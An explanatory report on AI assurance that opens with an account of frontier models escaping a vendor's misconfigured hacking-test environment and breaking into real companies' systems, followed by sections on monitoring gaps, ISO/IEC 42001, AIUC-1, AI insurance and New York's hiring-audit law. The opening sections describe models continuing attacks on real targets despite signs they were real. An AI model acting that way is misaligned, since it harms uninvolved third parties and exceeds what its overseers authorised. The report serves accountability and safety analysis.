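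Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It said neither side had known about the connection, and it listed checks both could have made, such as testing internet access beforehand and reading the records more thoroughly. It promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that a configuration error at Irregular had put a Meta model online, where it exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. Meta named neither the model nor the company and did not say when the test took place. OpenAI also described a test at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which the name of a fictional target matched a real website. OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured environment, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes on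 his blog.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a case. In September, Google said its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says it was the one to notify Irregular, on 27 July.

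Anthropic's count of the incidents later rose to four. While gathering records for METR, which is reviewing the incidents, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including one that showed an early version of Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. The same partner had built all four tests, so models had been getting out of its environment for about six months before anyone noticed.

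### Irregular's explanation

Irregular traced the incidents to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name without realizing that a little-known website already used it. Internet access was open by mistake, and in a handful of runs a model targeted the real site. In November Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure. He told an audience in London that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, by which he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it.

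A single scenario doesn't fit Anthropic's account that each incident came from a different scenario. The matching name can't explain the Mythos 5 incident, but the open connection could explain all the incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several break-ins with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes him as saying that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. The post omits the total number of incidents and who is responsible for the repairs.

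Irregular also let its customers speak first. Its post opens by saying that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but later mentions only "some of the relevant parties". Google had not yet confirmed anything. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on 7 August whether other clients had been affected, and Irregular declined to say. Its contracts may well require this, and a company with so few clients has good reason to respect their wishes. As a result, the public learned about Gemini about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google.

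The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in July and handled it differently. It had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking test, and in 10 of 122 runs the models took unauthorised actions against real projects and people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute found no resulting harm. Within weeks it had named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. Public funding had not made its tests safer, but the institute had no paying customers to wait for before disclosing the incidents.

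### Who was supposed to look?

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so the fault would have had almost no effect on the scores the developers were buying. But the chance of an incident grows with the number of runs. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a job of 5,000 independent simulations has a 39% chance of including at least one incident.

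Such rare events are easy to miss in a spot check. If a reviewer reads a random share $s$ of the transcripts and $k$ of them contain a break-in, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

Anthropic's first search found six such runs. Reading 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have given a 6% chance of finding any of them, and reading 10% a 47% chance. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) admits that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs were over. The company had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which in these cases belonged to someone else.

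The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter of 10 August in which Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic, Irregular's customer, whether it had verified Irregular's environment. They also asked why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, what the company logged and monitored, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review those arrangements.

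Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. In a second letter he asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs matter because they record which computers a model connected to, regardless of how the model described them. A transcript records what the model wrote and did, so if the model mistakes a real website for part of the game, a reader of the transcript may make the same mistake.

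Casar set a deadline of 15 September. Anthropic's admissions about sampling and its single layer of defence partly answer his questions about transcripts, but they don't establish who kept the network logs or who should have read them. Later that month, three House Democrats asked five developers, including Google and Meta, for a full list of such incidents, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*.

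Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of behaviour that looks like an attack. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing. Irregular is probably right that software struggles to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But checking whether a supposedly sealed network can reach the internet is much simpler, and doing so before the runs began would have exposed the fault.

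The unread transcripts also contained evidence about how the models behave. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' aims, but it has since retreated from this view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

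These rates come from simulations and may not carry over to real systems. Still, Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached strangers' computers, but not why some of them kept going. Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release checks that its models would behave this badly. The developers had paid for tests of the models' skill, and the records of those tests had contained evidence of recklessness for months.

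### One fault, four customers

Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. To model the supplier's part, suppose a test environment has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. Four developers could each build their own, or they could all rent one from a specialist, who might be better at the work and halve the risk.

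| Arrangement | At least one developer affected | All four affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate environments, 5% risk each | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 0.20 |
| One shared environment, 5% risk | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| One shared environment, 2.5% risk | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.10 |

When developers share a specialist, their tests fail at the same time. Sharing doesn't raise the average number of developers affected, and a competent specialist lowers it. But simultaneous failures are worse if the whole industry then has to stop testing at once, or if developers rely on comparing their results to find mistakes, because comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that skews every customer's score in the same direction.

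Sharing also weakens each customer's reason to check. If a thorough inspection costs £100,000 and would save each of four customers £40,000, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain £60,000. The supplier could solve this by inspecting once and charging each customer £25,000, but only if the customers can tell whether it has done the inspection. Irregular's customers include some of the most technically capable companies in the world, and there is little sign that any of them checked.

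The record of 2026 doesn't show that developers would be safer with their own environments. OpenAI's models escaped from a test that OpenAI ran itself. Anthropic found that its models had made use of several misconfigurations in its internal test environments, though none led to a break-in outside them. Sharing a supplier also made the search for the fault easier, because Irregular could trace it across its other customers within days of Anthropic reporting it on 27 July. If four developers had each built a faulty environment, each would have had to find its own fault.

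Customers who share a supplier benefit from Irregular's expertise and the chance to compare models, and they can keep both benefits while checking the test environment themselves. The danger comes from relying on the supplier's reputation instead of checking.

### New conditions for testing

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them, and it now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Instructions must specify which systems the model may touch, and they should be phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact, which may be false. A monitor should watch each run live and end it if the model goes beyond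 these limits.

Testers should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. These practices include no minimum time for a test, even though Lahav named time pressure as a cause of the failure.

Irregular disabled the faulty test and says it is greatly expanding human review of what models do. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and it plans to agree each test's setup with the customer in writing. It has promised a white paper on best practice. Lahav still thinks some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet, and the AI Security Institute agrees. Anthropic allows this case by case, if the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted targets.

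In October three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which a capable agent breaks the limits of its task without anyone telling it to. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, points out that these contracts usually define the targets and the excluded systems but assume that the test environment works as both sides believe. It argues that a customer who learns of a fault months later should be able to find out whether its own tests ran on the faulty setup. The tester would then have to record the configuration of every run.

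Such a right would belong to the customer. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no contract with Irregular or the developers, so they would have to rely on the law. According to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulators. When The Record asked in August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed any regulator.

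## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: certificates and insurance

Irregular's customers could have inspected its test network themselves, but most companies that buy AI products have neither the access nor the staff to inspect a supplier. Many ask for a certificate instead. The best-known certificate for AI companies follows ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how a company manages its AI work. A newer one, AIUC-1, covers how a particular AI agent behaves. The start-up that launched AIUC-1 in 2025 also sells insurance against the agent's mistakes.

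### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, duties and regular checks by which a company runs part of its business. A chemical plant might have one for pollution and another for workplace accidents. ISO/IEC 42001 requires one for AI. The company has to work out what could go wrong with its AI, decide what to do about it, and keep records of whether it did so. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give false answers or help a criminal.

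Suppose a lender uses a model to rank loan applications. To meet the standard, it must:

1. Write down which products and departments the system covers.
2. Adopt an AI policy and make senior managers answerable for it.
3. List the risks, choose a response to each, and assess how the model could affect applicants and society.
4. Go through a list of 38 controls, such as rules for data quality and for suppliers, and justify leaving any out.
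5. Keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

A lender might decide that its model could treat older applicants unfairly, and compare rejection rates by age every month. An auditor would ask to see the comparisons and what the lender did when they showed a problem. The auditor wouldn't normally run the model on a fresh set of applications to test whether it is fair.

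The lender hires a certification body, because ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, doesn't certify companies itself. The audit has two stages. The auditors first read the lender's documents to judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow those documents. The lender must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one is usually enough. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors do a shorter check every year and repeat the full audit before it expires.

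National accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands check the certifiers, partly by reviewing their files and watching some of their audits. BSI, a large British certifier, advertises accreditation from all three for ISO/IEC 42001 on its sales page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. An accredited certifier may not advise a client on the management system it will certify. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the usual weakness of developer-pays reviews remains.

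### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its outside certifications, which it says provide independent validation of its risk frameworks. The certificate means that an auditor found that Anthropic's processes, within a stated scope, met the standard. It doesn't certify that Claude is truthful or hard to misuse. Anthropic doesn't need a new certificate for each new model, because the certificate covers how the company works. A customer relying on the certificate should check its stated scope, since a company can certify one product line and leave out the rest.

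Anthropic had met the standard by August 2025, months before the first known break-in from Irregular's test environment. A company can have the documented process for managing suppliers that the standard expects without ever testing whether a supplier's sealed network can reach the internet. Auditors who sample records for a few days would be unlikely to notice that this test was missing.

### The record of ISO 14001

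ISO 14001, the environmental standard, dates from 1996 and works in much the same way. A factory can earn the certificate however much it pollutes, as long as it has a system for managing its pollution. Researchers have had decades to compare certified factories with others, using pollution data and inspection records that have no real equivalent for AI.

The comparison is still difficult, because well-run factories may be the first to seek a certificate. Suppose emissions fall by 20% at certified factories and by 15% at the rest. If emissions at the certified factories were already falling five points faster before they joined, certification explains none of the difference.

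Szymanski and Tiwari (2004), in *ISO 14001 and the Reduction of Toxic Emissions*, followed 264 certified factories in the United States from 1996 to 2001 and found that emissions fell at 75% of them. This is weak evidence for the standard, because emissions may have fallen at uncertified factories too. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They describe certified firms as members of a kind of club who share its good reputation, which gives firms a reason to join. However, their result is about compliance, and a factory can comply with the law without polluting less than before.

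*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* took earlier improvement into account. It compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that didn't, over 12 years and in six areas such as energy use and waste. The two groups' rates of improvement did not differ significantly in any area. The certified firms may have done slightly better on energy and waste, and slightly worse on air emissions. With only 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

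Other research is just as mixed. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several studies that found only weak effects and several that found none. They suspect the effect depends on how much a factory already pollutes. Their own results for American makers of transport equipment suggest that certification can reduce on-site pollution at large firms.

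Based on this evidence, ISO/IEC 42001 could do some good, but certification isn't a reliable sign that a company behaves much better than an uncertified one. The clearest benefit was better compliance with rules that government inspectors already enforced. AI companies face far fewer such rules, so a management system has less compliance to improve.

### The allegations against Delve

A certificate that changes little can still win customers, so some companies will want one as cheaply and quickly as possible. Critics accuse Delve, an American start-up, of supplying fakes to meet that demand. Delve sold software that helps companies through security audits. Its main business was SOC 2, a report in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on how well a supplier protects its customers' data. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, says Delve had raised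 $32 million at a $300 million valuation. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the three other kinds of compliance work that the post says Delve sold, so the case concerns the wider trade in certificates.

The accusations come from *Delve*, an anonymous post by DeepDelver that drew on leaked files. It claimed that some clients' public security pages listed protections nobody had put in place. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also alleged that audit conclusions existed before the audit period had ended and that controls passed despite missing evidence. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

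Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The start-up programme Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral, but neither event proves the allegations.

The templates could explain much of the repeated wording, since auditors reuse text for similar clients, but not a conclusion written before the auditor had seen the evidence, if that happened. Delve's point about the auditors is formally correct, but it would reassure customers only if the auditors did their own checking.

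ComplianceHub, a trade site, reports that Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a hacking test included. If skilled staff cost $200 an hour, $6,000 pays for 30 hours of work across the whole package. A low price isn't proof of fraud, and ComplianceHub says a competitor, Vanta, sells a basic SOC 2 package for about $5,000. Software can save hours of collecting documents, but a company that needs the report only for a customer's questionnaire has little reason to pay for the work that software can't do.

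### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) says the same can't happen to its certificate. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company launched with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of the evaluator METR. Kvist expects the market for insuring agents to reach $500 billion by 2030.

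AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas, which Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes:

| Area | Examples of what a company needs |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limits on access, safeguards against leaks |
| Security | Attack tests, defences against hidden instructions |
| Safety | Outside testing, human review of harmful answers |
| Reliability | Tests for false answers and unauthorised use of tools |
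| Accountability | A named owner, plans for when the agent fails |
| Society | Guardrails against hacking and threats to national security |

The company first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its safeguards and paperwork and help to fix them. AIUC then tests the agent by attacking it. For example, a tester might send a refund agent an email containing a hidden instruction to pay out £5,000, and see whether it does so. Schellman says certification involves thousands of such scenarios, based on real incidents. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the company's evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Afterwards, AIUC repeats its tests every quarter and the auditor returns every year.

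Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first approved auditor, and BSI now also audits companies' policies and controls for the scheme. One listed company, Alpharun, makes AI tools for coaching sales staff (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*). ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices and voice agents, bought what AIUC calls the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

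These tests show what the agent does when someone attacks it, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, claims that nobody can commoditise such a certificate, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't. This is partly right, since a Delve-style template would not help an agent resist an attack. But AIUC chooses the attacks and the pass mark, and a competitor could offer an easier test under a similar name.

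In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out other weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define an AI agent, so the company decides what to submit and with which tools and data. A certificate for an agent that only reads invoices would be of little use to a customer whose version can also pay them. Some requirements on safety and society call for judgement, and a company can meet them with documents alone. Zeltser advises customers to check which model version the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

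### What a certificate is worth to an insurer

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. An insurer with many such clients needs $100,000 a year from each to cover claims, before expenses. A certificate that halves the chance of a loss saves the insurer $50,000 a year in claims per client, and the insurer can therefore charge less. If expenses and profit make up 35% of every premium, the client pays about $154,000 a year without the certificate and $77,000 with it.

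An insurer can't give the full discount if some certified clients are no safer than before. Ignoring expenses, the discount it can afford is

$$D = s\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of a loss before and after a real improvement, $L$ is the size of the loss, and $s$ is the share of certified clients that really improved. If $s$ is 60%, the discount falls from $50,000 to $30,000. A company that spends $40,000 a year on real improvements and a strict audit then loses $10,000 by doing so, while one that gets the certificate for $6,000 and changes nothing gains $24,000. More companies will copy the second one, which lowers $s$ and the discount further.

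Kvist argues for linking certificates to insurance because insurers pay the claims and so have a reason to keep the certificate strict. He compares this to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their cars have airbags.

### Whose money is at stake?

AIUC does several jobs that separate organisations do under ISO/IEC 42001.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | ISO and its partner IEC | AIUC, with outside contributors |
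| Approve the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Help the company prepare | Its own staff or a consultant | AIUC |
| Attack the AI system | Not required for the certificate | AIUC |
| Audit the company's processes | Certification body | Schellman or BSI |
| Issue the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |
| Sell insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 don't cover its work on AIUC-1, because AIUC itself approves the auditors for that scheme. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, a non-profit that calls for independent audits of frontier developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

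Zeltser's closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and inflated many of their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a rating agency lost nothing directly when a rating was wrong, whereas AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused losses.

How much AIUC would lose depends on who pays the claims. AIUC relies on established insurers to back its policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. Such firms usually earn a commission. If AIUC received 15% of a $100,000 premium, it would keep $15,000 even if the insured AI agent later caused a $5 million loss, and the insurer would pay nearly all of that loss. AIUC would have more at stake if its contract cut the commission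 after years with high claims. The insurers could also stop backing its policies, but if losses are rare, AIUC might sell lenient certificates for years before they noticed a problem.

The insurers behind AIUC have the stronger reason to want strict tests, and they can demand to see its results. That is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, where no one who relies on the certificate has both money at risk and the power to change the audit. Armilla AI also combines certification and insurance. It sells AI liability policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market and includes a certification in each one.

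American insurers have set standards successfully before. Kvist cites Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry to test electrical goods, and insurers' crash tests for cars. The car tests were less prone to conflicts of interest than AIUC-1, because insurers paid for them and car makers could not choose their tester.

### Losses too rare to price

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will make most AI systems much safer, because insurers struggled to improve cyber security. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little idea how often they happened. Past claims were also a poor guide to new kinds of attack. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

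Insurers also found it hard to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on a client's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

Insurers could be just as short of evidence about AI losses. Suppose an insurer covers 100 certified agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a loss, and 100 uncertified agents, each with a 2% chance. After a year, there is about a 39% chance that the certified group will have had at least as many losses as the uncertified group. To detect the difference reliably, the insurer would need around 2,300 agents in each group for a year, or fewer agents for longer. The companies would probably have replaced the models by then.

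In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that every new risk starts without a history of losses, and that AI is unusually easy to test. An insurer can attack a client's agent thousands of times without waiting for a disaster. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses and require certain protections. Trout works at AIUC, though he did the underlying research before he joined.

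Testing gives insurers information that questionnaires don't, but they can't set a price from a test result alone. If an agent obeys 3 in 1,000 hidden instructions, the insurer still has to estimate how many real attackers will try and what each success will cost. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends building the price from scenarios, as cyber insurers did before they had good claims data. The underwriter first asks what the agent can change without a person's approval. A chatbot that drafts replies and an agent that sends payments may use the same model, but an error by the payment agent can cost far more. The underwriter then estimates the damage in each scenario and adjusts for the client's safeguards.

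This may be accurate enough to make companies hesitate before giving an agent access to their bank account. As Trout argues, even a crude premium that rises with the amount of work an agent does would discourage reckless use. But it wouldn't reward a company for choosing a safer model unless the insurer could tell which model was safer. Tomei and colleagues describe how rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to fit new roofs, but insurers know far more about how roofs fail than about how agents fail.

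Schwarcz and Wolff also warn that an insurer can reduce its losses without making anyone safer. After a cyber attack, insurers often supply lawyers, who may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong in case a court sees the record. Trout accepts that this happens. Both sides therefore want laws that force AI companies to disclose more, which would also give insurers the data they lack.

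### Losses too large to cover

An insurer pays for a loss only up to the limit of its policy. Leung and colleagues list AIUC's limit as $50 million, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $50,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster, though it would have reason to spend up to $100,000 a year to prevent a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. Insurance may therefore direct safety work towards frequent, moderate losses, much as other customers of AI safety do.

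Many insurers would rather not cover AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover (aicentral, in *The coverage gap*). An insurer that excludes AI harm has no reason to demand safeguards against it. The insured company must then pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful if it can afford to pay.

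Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they advertised cover for about 53% of the combinations of threat and product, excluded 20%, and were unclear about the rest. These figures come mostly from sales material and press reports, and the actual contracts probably provide less cover. False answers were among the most widely covered threats. No product covered a failure of one widely used model that affected many insurers' clients at once.

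The last gap, correlated losses, is the hardest to close. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of a $5 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 20 a year, totaling roughly $55 million to $145 million in most years. If all the clients use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year either way, but few insurers could survive a $5 billion loss. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but can't price a failure that spreads from one model to thousands of clients.

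Much of insurers' exposure to AI agents may already sit in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the share at more than 90%, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report, which had co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, also describes a severe scenario with $100 billion in direct losses. Some people in the industry suspect exaggeration, because AIUC gains if insurers and their clients decide they need special AI cover.

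Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, 30 times the limit of AIUC's policy. Insurers therefore have the least oversight of the companies whose models could do the most damage.

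Trout thinks they should form a mutual, an insurer that its own policyholders control. The benefit would come from inspection, since members who had to help pay for each other's disasters would have a reason to check each other's safety. He concedes that spreading the cost of a catastrophe among a few companies would achieve little. As a precedent, he cites American nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s, these insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government estimated one in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers were roughly right.

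But the law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, and most American utilities had regional monopolies when these arrangements began, so they could let one another's inspectors into their plants without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the details of their models. They would probably join a mutual insurer with real powers of inspection only if governments required the insurance or their investors refused to keep bearing the risk.

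## New York City's hiring law: an audit market created by statute

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but it was the first to require outside audits of commercial algorithms, so researchers have had time to study what the auditors sold and what effect the audits had.

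### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify applicants for a job or a promotion. This can include a program that sorts CVs before anyone reads them, because screening is part of the decision. The law does not apply to software that looks for people who haven't applied, according to the city's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023).

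The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that this means the software's output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose two banks rent the same program. One gives the program's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first bank needs an audit, and each bank decides for itself whether its use of the program meets the definition.

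A covered employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it, but it doesn't have to offer them a human reviewer instead. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The company that makes the software has no duties under the law, though it often holds the data that the auditor needs.

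### Impact ratios

The required calculation is short. The final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) tells auditors to find the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and to compare it with the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

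If a program selects 50 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 200 in another, the rates are 25% and 15%, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.60 (15% divided by 25%). Auditors must repeat the calculation for combinations of sex and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women.

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the example, the program would have to select 40 people from the second group to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the software, although doing so may violate other laws against discrimination.

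When software produces scores instead of decisions, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published audit would show only the 0.92.

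### What the students found

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. They found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers, notices to applicants from 13, and both from 11. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

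These counts do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, consider itself exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published a report. If the law covered 10% of the 267, about half of the covered employers had published one. If it covered 60%, about 9% had.

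The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. This may have protected some applicants from a biased program, or only helped the employer avoid an audit.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in separate interviews, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

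An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result, because regulators and rejected applicants could use it as evidence. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing a bad result added a 5% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, the expected cost would be $50,000. An employer that cared only about money would then hide the audit unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 9%.

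### A larger collection

Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it seems, because a single audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 ratios has an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 37% of audits will have at least one that is. Still, many employers evidently publish unfavourable figures, so concealment can't fully explain the good results in 2023.

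The collection also shows that an audit can follow the rules and still reveal little. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. For example, a program might select 50 of 200 applicants in one group and 44 of 200 in another, a ratio of 0.88 between the selection rates, and reject 40 more people whose group nobody recorded. If all 40 belonged to the second group, the true ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 under the worst assumption of this kind. The figure was 28% under the probably more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

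An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores didn't measure how the software treats real people. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

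Although the law requires a new audit every year, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### The auditors and their clients

Eleven auditors produced the reports in the collection. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each accounted for 20% of them, and BABL AI for 16%. The auditors averaged four published reports each in 16 months, so the market is small even if many more audits went unpublished.

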